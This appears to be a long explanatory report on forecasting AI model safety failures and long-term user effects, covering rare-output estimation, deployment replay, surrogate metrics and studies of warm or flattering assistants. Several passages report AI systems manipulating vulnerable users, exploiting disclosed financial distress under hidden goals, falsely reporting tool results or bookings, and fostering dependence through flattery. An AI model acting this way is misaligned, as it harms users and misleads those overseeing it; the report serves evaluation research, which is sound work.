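A test made of difficult prompts can also become too easy to detect changes in the failure rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared results on OpenAI's collection of challenging prompts with live traffic after each release. Every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, but the rate of extremist content in live traffic changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18 at each release.

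### Extrapolating from repeated samples

A model that answers a prompt safely once may give a harmful answer another time, because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

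Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity toward a pattern associated with harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the copy and gave each harmful one a weight of

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy

Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it once in 5. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. In the experiments, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

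The method requires access to the model's exact probabilities, so outsiders usually can't apply it to a commercial assistant. It also estimates the risk of one prompt at a time. Harmless rewording sometimes changed that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may not predict the risk of another well.

To account for variation between prompts, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. They then used the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

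For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each fail at least once in 10⁴ attempts, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least once in 10³. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by three quarters, from 4 to 3. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore fail about once in 10^2.25 attempts, or 1 in 178, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 49.

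Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

A tenfold margin is wide, but it is more informative than a test that found no failures. The larger uncertainty is whether the straight line continues at product scale. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of this team's traffic requires four. They also assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, so the forecast doesn't cover changes in what users ask for.

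### Replaying real conversations

A team can keep the test close to real use by reusing conversations that people have already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method of this kind called Deployment Simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
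2. Have the candidate write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model grade every response against fixed criteria for each known kind. The share that fails is the forecast for live traffic.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered unsafe content, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. They used only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer, and only conversations with users who allow OpenAI to use their data.

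A model may recognise a written test and behave better than it would with users. Replay avoids this problem. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all the traditional tests.

OpenAI's best result was in predicting the direction of change. When the live rate of an unsafe-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 cases out of 13 (92%). The hard prompts were right in 7 (54%), and three of their six misses were on extremism, where they had produced no failures. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the hard prompts in 16. Most of these predictions are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the live results,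 and replay was right about all four large changes and the hard prompts about two.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. The table gives unsafe or dishonest responses per 100,000 for some GPT-5.4 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | Hard-prompt forecast | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
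| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | none | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | none | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says its automated search would have found the behavior before that release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

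The rows on delusions and dependence matter most for a warmer assistant. GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful dependence about 2.5 times as often as GPT-5.2 did, but the replay had forecast a rate below GPT-5.2's. For delusions, dependence and self-harm, assuming no change would have given a better forecast than the replay. Chance may explain part of this, since a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 is only about six cases in the GPT-5.2 sample of roughly 200,000 conversations. But chance can't easily explain the error on dependence, where the replay produced about 21 cases and the live rate would have produced about 64.

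Replay's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and it did not do better overall on the preregistered statistical test. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts would be most useful in those categories, but a team can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

Replay's advantage over hard prompts also shrank during the analysis. The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, improved their method, and registered new ones after the release but before they saw the live results. They later found a mistake in how they had calculated the hard-prompt forecasts. After they corrected it, replay led in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8.

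To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. A faithful replay would reproduce the live rates, so any gap must come from the replay procedure, not from a change in what users ask. The gap they found explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between its test software and the live product, and says it has since removed that difference.

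The same figures are the closest OpenAI's paper comes to updating the October 2025 estimates. They count unsafe replies, not users in distress, so they can't show whether distress has become more or less common among ChatGPT users.

An unreleased assistant can't safely edit live files or send real requests during a test, so the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge that saw one real and one simulated session initially mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

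Replay tests a single response from the candidate, and the current version wrote all the earlier ones. If the warmer candidate draws a user into dependence over 50 messages, replay will only show how it responds after 49 messages with a less warm assistant. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in early experiments. The team should still test whole conversations, because its candidate differs from the current version in warmth, which may affect users gradually.

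OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day at the team's scale, but a replay of a million conversations would have only a 10% chance of including it.

### Replay with public conversations

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for such private data. WildChat's participants agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models.

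In the main paper's comparison, which covers three of the models, WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the full set of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate, so an error that large would not be unusual for an outside auditor.

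Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories tied to tool use and longer tasks, which hardly occur in the old conversations. WildChat is also a poor source for harm that develops slowly, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

### Harm that only a few users receive

A failure can be rare overall but routine for a particular group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on users' ratings might cause this. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to go ahead.

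Even when the minority made up 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a policy would score higher on average satisfaction. If telling the 2% what they wanted to hear raised the satisfied share among them from 80% to 95%, overall satisfaction would rise by 0.3 points, more than half of the gain the team is looking for. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

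The researchers' attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved scores on safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a booking task, however, the policy trained with this filter learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice than the original policy's false claims that failed bookings had succeeded.

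This early result comes from simulated users and small models, though harmful behaviour also emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The background descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible, which is a clearer signal than real users would give. The effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can lead a model to target vulnerable users, but not that any released assistant does so.

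Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found a related behaviour, with a different cause, in widely used models. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers toward an option that the model wouldn't otherwise recommend. They sent each model pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial strain to do it. Among the nine open-weight models, exploitative replies were 10.4 percentage points more common when customers disclosed financial strain than when they sent the matched message, and 6.7 points more common when they disclosed distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know it well.

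Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise exploitative replies. The best type of detector was 79% accurate, while general language models used as judges averaged at most 62%. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 79% would be far too low for live traffic. If 1 reply in 1,000 were exploitative and the detector were 79% accurate on both exploitative and other replies, only about 1 flag in 270 would be correct.

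The team also can't simply identify a vulnerable 2% and protect them. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that people's susceptibility to manipulative replies varies with the reply's framing, and that appeals to authority or emotion have the strongest effects. Someone who resists flattery about their work may give in to it when they are frightened.

The team can still test the candidate by writing matched pairs of conversations that are identical except for a sign of distress or dependence, running both through the candidate, and having people grade the replies. If the candidate fails in 1% of the ordinary conversations and 10% of the others, about 100 of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A random sample would need about 5,000 conversations to include 100 from a group that makes up 2% of traffic. The test only covers signs that someone thought to include, so the team should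 take some of them from real conversations that ended badly.

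## Judging long-term satisfaction from short tests

Graders can spot a dangerous reply as soon as the assistant has written it, but some effects of an assistant take months to appear. The team's A/B test lasts a week. Even if people come back more often during that week when they have the warmer candidate, the team doesn't know how the change will affect them over the next six months. It might care about any of three outcomes:

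- **Continued use:** whether people still use the assistant.
- **Satisfaction on reflection:** whether people who know how its advice turned out are glad they asked.
- **Welfare:** whether their health, work and friendships are better for using it, whatever they think of it.

Continued use, satisfaction and welfare can differ. A student who passes a course with the assistant's help and never opens it again is satisfied and better off, but is recorded as a lost user. A lonely person may talk to the assistant every night and be glad of it while seeing less and less of their friends. Developers know most about continued use because their servers record it. They have to ask people about satisfaction, and to learn about welfare they have to find out what happens away from the assistant.

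### Predicting six months from one week

Few teams can wait six months before each decision. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that experiments at online platforms typically last between three days and three months, and that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 a year. These companies care about results over quarters and years, so they rely on surrogates, which are short-term measurements that predict the later outcome. The simplest kind, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate, is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as seven-day return used to predict six-month return.

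A surrogate index combines several measurements into one prediction. The team takes past users whose later behaviour it already knows, and fits a model that predicts the six-month outcome Y from S, what each user did in the first week, and X, what the team knew about them beforehand:

index = expected Y, given S and X

It then calculates the index for every user in the new test. The predicted long-term effect is the average index in the candidate's arm minus the average in the control arm.

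The prediction depends on the change affecting Y only through the measurements in S. Suppose the candidate flatters people, which raises seven-day return by 2%. In past data, six-month use rose by half as much as seven-day return, so the index predicts a gain of 1%. But people slowly learn that the assistant praises everything, and this loss of trust, which the team didn't measure, lowers six-month use by 3%.

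predicted effect = 0.5 × 2% = +1%

true effect = 0.5 × 2% − 3% = −2%

Testing more users wouldn't correct this. Adding a question about trust to the index would help if trust had already begun to fall in the first week, but people may take longer than that to notice. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change violates the assumption in its classic form, because the change keeps affecting people after the test ends; in this case, the candidate will still be flattering them in week 20.

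The team may also be wrong about how much seven-day return matters. Suppose half its users need the assistant for work. Of these, 90% return within a week and 80% are still active after six months. The other half are casual users, of whom 30% return and 20% are still active. Within each half, people who return in the first week are no more likely to stay than people who don't. But if the team pools the two halves, 65% of those who returned are still active after six months, compared with 27.5% of those who didn't. If a reminder email raised seven-day return by 2 points, an index built on this data would predict a 0.75-point rise in six-month use. The true effect would be zero, because the email wouldn't change whether people need the assistant for work.

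Controlling for more user characteristics may not fix this. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, the music service, in which researchers compared the true effects with estimates from observational data. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with rich controls.

The index can also look more precise than a direct measurement. In the example above, the index takes only two values, 65% and 27.5%, so it varies much less between people than actual six-month use does, and its confidence interval would be a little over a third as wide. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the index is wrong.

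A better source is past experiments that ran long enough to measure both the early and the late effect. Random assignment balances work users and casual users across the arms. But a team needs at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in its index, and most teams have too few. Chance also makes early effects seem to predict late ones, even when the changes being tested do nothing, because an arm that happens to get keener users will have high figures at both seven days and six months. The team can avoid this by splitting the users in each experiment at random and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

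Even a well-estimated relationship between short-term and long-term metrics can fail once the team starts to exploit it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement, then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

### How often the direction changes

These problems might be rare in practice. Sigerson and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, came out of a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities compared their experiences. Most did not think it was a common problem for a change to help at first and later do harm, or the reverse. They also thought published work exaggerates how often these reversals happen, because reversals make more interesting papers.

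The public evidence that participants cited mostly suggests that short-term results match long-term ones. At Netflix, the decision researchers would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Participants also said that a simple autosurrogate (the same metric measured over a shorter period) is often hard to improve on, and that managers distrust an elaborate index if nobody can explain why it moved.

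The Netflix figure is reassuring, but it covers only the first two months. The rate of disagreement could also be higher among the changes that matter. For example, if 160 of the 200 changes had clearly failed at both dates, the ten disagreements would fall among the other 40, and the early decision would have been wrong for a quarter of them. However, a disagreement is not necessarily a reversal, since the decision also changes when a gain shrinks until it is no longer significant.

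Participants said reversals are more common for a few kinds of change. One is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is travel pricing, where people book at different times in advance. The kind closest to the team's decision is a change to the quality or relevance of what people see, and Sigerson and colleagues cite several examples.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
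|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters from its feed for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity overall after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
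| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | More effort spent on refining searches | Fewer return visits |

In each case, people may have needed time to learn how good the product was. The Facebook filters that mattered most targeted clickbait and pages filled with adverts. Readers click on a clickbait headline before they find out what is behind it. Flattery may work similarly, which is a reason to treat a change in an assistant's personality as one of the exceptions. However, nobody has yet published a comparable two-year test of an assistant.

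The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. A novelty effect is a response to the newness of a change, and it wears off. At Pinterest, a badge on the app first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Some effects grow instead. Workshop participants said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, only about 15% of it will have appeared by the end of a seven-day test.

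The team therefore can't apply one correction to every test. It can plot the difference between the arms by the number of days since each person first got the candidate, to see whether the difference shrinks or grows. It can also look separately at people who are new to the assistant, since a warmer tone isn't a change for someone who never knew the old one. Some platforms ignore the first few days of data, but that may not be enough if people take weeks to get used to a personality.

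A short test also includes too few occasional users. Everyone who uses the assistant daily will appear in a seven-day test, but only about 23% of those who use it one day a month will. If warmth appeals mainly to daily users, the test will overstate the effect of warmth on everyone else.

Most of the workshop's evidence comes from feeds, search and streaming, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. Even their long-term outcomes are mostly measures of usage or revenue. The Facebook experiment shows that people used the site less after two years with fewer quality filters, but not whether they were less satisfied or worse off.

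### Approval and later regret

There is some evidence on what users of AI assistants approve of at the time and regret afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would give the user false beliefs, substitute the assistant's moral judgments for the user's own, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

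To see whether people disliked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when a user appeared from the transcript to have already adopted a false belief.

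Ratings were well below average when someone had acted on the assistant's words in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The ratings were low partly because regret was often one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases. But the contrast still makes sense, because someone who has sent the message and seen the reply knows how the advice turned out, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never find out that it doesn't exist.

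The study doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, each rating covers a whole conversation, and only some people leave ratings. Differences in subject matter could also explain the result, as they could with the thumbs ratings at Meta, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes that explanation less likely.

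They also tested whether training would reinforce the behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly for a high score barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Such a reward model apparently wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

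Experiments on flattery can separate cause from correlation. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable.

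People who got the flattering version gave themselves 25% higher ratings for being in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Based on these results, a developer who relied on ratings and return visits would choose the version that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

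The experiment measured intentions right after one conversation, so it doesn't show who later apologised or came back. It also had no neutral assistant, so some of the gap may come from people's dislike of a model instructed to find fault with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, brings the total to three experiments and 2,405 people. It again finds that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

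*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five later studies with 3,075 participants, which add a neutral assistant and a longer period of use. In one study, the researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day for three weeks. The paper's title states its main finding. If this holds up, flattery may increase return visits partly by making human interaction less appealing.

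### A month with a friendly assistant

The experiment closest to the team's own decision varied friendliness rather than flattery. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions, ranging from cold and formal to intensely warm, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. The warmer versions, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship. Each person got one version at random, and 89% completed the study.

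After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the colder ones more engaging than they had at first. If the gap closed at a steady rate, a test covering only the first five conversations would have measured it at about 10 points, more than twice its final size.

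Attachment did not fade in the same way. Compared with the colder versions, the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month had increased their wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points. People's sense that the assistant understood them declined over the same month, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists associate with dependence.

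People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful (the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from about −1.9 to 2.3). There was no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or on social health (loneliness and social connection). For emotional health, the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small effects within a month. The relationship-seeking versions did improve people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the four weeks. Giving the assistant a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

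The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. The researchers had also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and after a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the personal group than in the politics group. The personal group seem to have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed, because their emotional health was about the same as that of a separate group who had talked to the assistant only once. But this second comparison is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the personal group or the separate group.

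Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they wanted the assistant more over time while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence on its own, since about a quarter of people would fall into this category if wanting and liking both drifted at random. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one.

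The study also can't show whether warmth brings people back, because participants talked to the assistant on a fixed schedule. Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that peak. The team therefore can't assume that its candidate will be more appealing, or create more attachment, just because it is warmer than the current version.

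A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave less reason for concern about an engaging manner. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

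People who used the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the assistant, compared with 4.4 minutes for text users. After adjustment for time spent, they scored slightly lower than text users on emotional dependence (0.11 points on a five-point scale) and loneliness (0.03 points on a four-point scale). Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics.

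Adjusting for time spent talking makes these results harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time would leave out that harm. People who spent more time with the assistant ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But they weren't assigned to talk longer, so loneliness could have caused the extra use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

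Average dependence also started very low, at 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The team should expect little effect in most users. In the companion study of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of voice mode. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that platform averages may not reveal effects on such a group.

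The trials give the team no good reason to expect the warmer candidate to improve or damage the average user's health within a month. They suggest that its early appeal will partly wear off, and that users' attachment to it wouldn't be evidence that it benefits them. But a month is short, and the trials used GPT-4o and a Llama model from 2024, so the results may not apply to a year of using a current assistant.

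### Return visits and dependence

Companies still have to decide with the data they have, and return visits are among the easiest to collect. In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It said it cared less about time spent and clicks. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

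There is a good argument for this view. Users give a thumbs rating before they have tried the advice, but decide whether to return next month after trying it. A person who asks about a tax deadline, gets a wrong date and pays a fine is unlikely to trust the assistant with next year's taxes. Users can also easily switch to a competitor, so those who keep coming back have judged the assistant worth their time.

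But people also return to things that don't help them. In the experiments by Kirk and colleagues, people wanted more AI companionship after a month with a friendly assistant, although it was no more helpful and their health hadn't improved. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to return to the assistant that had made them less willing to apologise. The Bing test shows that people may also use a product more because it has stopped working properly.

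Return visits are a more reliable measure of satisfaction when people find out that advice was bad and blame the assistant for it. They usually do when it gives them a wrong tax deadline or code that won't run, but they may not when it advises them on a quarrel. If the assistant tells someone that their sister is being unreasonable and the sister stops calling, the person may take this as proof that the assistant was right and go back to it for comfort. The return visit then counts in the assistant's favour, even though it resulted from the harm the advice did.

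The assistant can also change what people want. The stronger wish for companionship in the month-long trial seems to have come from repeated use, since a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. People surveyed after a year with the warmer candidate would therefore be answering with tastes it had helped to form. Their approval would still matter, but they might not have chosen this outcome beforehand.

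Return visits are therefore reasonable evidence of continued use and, for tasks with quick and visible results, of usefulness. They are poor evidence of welfare when people come for comfort or personal advice. The team can learn more from return visits by analyzing these two kinds separately. Someone who comes back with a new spreadsheet problem probably got help with the last one, while someone who asks about the same worry for the thirtieth night may not have. A drop in repeat visits about one worry could mean the assistant helped.

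### Holdouts, delayed surveys and real outcomes

The most direct way to address the weaknesses of short tests is to keep the experiment running. In a long holdout, the team releases the candidate but leaves a random 1% of users, about 87,500 people, on the old version for six months or more. If 60% of users are normally still active after six months, comparing this group with everyone else gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.5 percentage points. The 2% fall in the flattery example would lower the active share from 60% to 58.8%, which the holdout would almost certainly detect.

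Drop-out causes little trouble when the outcome is use, because the team can count anyone who leaves as inactive. The main drawbacks of a holdout are that staff have to maintain an old model and that the people in it miss any real improvement. According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies therefore reserve long experiments for their most important changes, and usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. The long-term results that remain are not typical of everything a company tries.

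Fast development also makes it hard to isolate the effect of warmth. If the team releases a new version every month, the holdout will be six versions behind after six months, and the comparison will measure all of those changes together. To avoid this, the team would have to maintain two versions of the assistant that differ only in warmth, and add each later improvement to both.

A holdout measures only what people do in the product. To learn whether they are satisfied on reflection, the team can survey both arms after 30 days or six months. If 60% of users are glad they took the assistant's advice, detecting a change of 2 points requires about 9,600 answers per arm, which is inexpensive for a company of this size. But many people won't answer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up with them about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded, of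 whom 108 had stopped using chatbots.

Drop-out can reverse the result if dissatisfied people are less likely to answer, and especially if a candidate drives them away. Here is an invented example:

| | Current version | Warmer candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Truly glad they took the advice | 60% | 55% |
| Glad users who answer | 50% | 50% |
| Other users who answer | 25% | 10% |
| Overall response rate | 40% | 32% |
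| Share glad, among those who answer | 75% | 86% |

The candidate is worse by 5 points but appears better by 11. The team should suspect a problem from the gap in response rates. The team could then choose a random 1,000 people per arm from those who didn't answer, and offer them enough money or phone them often enough that nearly all respond. In this example, 50% of the current version's non-respondents would be glad, and 40% of the candidate's. Weighting respondents and non-respondents by their shares of the people surveyed in each arm gives the true figures of 60% for the current version and 55% for the candidate.

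*Living with AI Companions* instead used a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to respond and adjusts the results accordingly. This is cheaper but depends on assumptions about why people drop out. It works best when something affects whether people respond but not how they feel, such as a number of reminders that the team varies at random. The correction also can't establish cause and effect in an observational study. The study links lasting AI companionship with lower well-being, through less contact with other people, but people whose friendships were already weakening may have turned to the chatbot more.

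Satisfaction surveys are also limited because a user who believes in a conspiracy that the assistant confirmed will sincerely say it helped. The team can get closer to measuring welfare by asking about events instead of opinions, such as whether the talk went ahead, whether the person passed the exam, or whether they are speaking to their sister again. For the panicking speaker, a question the following evening would be enough.

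A test that measures only whether people followed an AI's advice can count the advice as a success even when it doesn't improve their long-term well-being. In an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues note that the research found no discernible long-term benefit to their well-being.

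Real outcomes have many causes, so an assistant's influence on them is usually small. If 70% of students pass an exam and the candidate changes this by one percentage point, the team needs about 33,600 follow-ups per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The team also has to ask for personal information that many users would rather keep private. Users who like the assistant may describe events more favourably. Official records would avoid this bias, but they exist for few of the things people ask about. The method also favours outcomes that are quick and easy to count, so the team might learn much more about exams than about friendships.

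Each remedy is expensive, so the team can't use them for every version. It can run one long holdout on a major change in personality, survey both arms, and follow up a sample of conversations about personal advice. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are very useful for checking a surrogate. If the seven-day test predicts a gain of 1% and the holdout shows a loss of 2%, the team will know not to trust the same prediction for the next change in tone. If the two agree, the team has some reason to trust short tests of similar changes, though not of a new feature or of notifications.

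## Choosing what to test and what to release

Six-month holdouts are too slow for most decisions, and capacity for seven-day A/B tests is limited. With 10% of traffic in each arm and one shared control, the team can test at most nine candidates a week, and testing all nine gives 90% of users an experimental version. Making candidates is much easier than testing them, because one training run can leave dozens of saved copies of a model, each of which can be run with several system prompts. According to *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a study of an assistant at Meta, a typical experiment there settles only a few of the comparisons teams would like to make.

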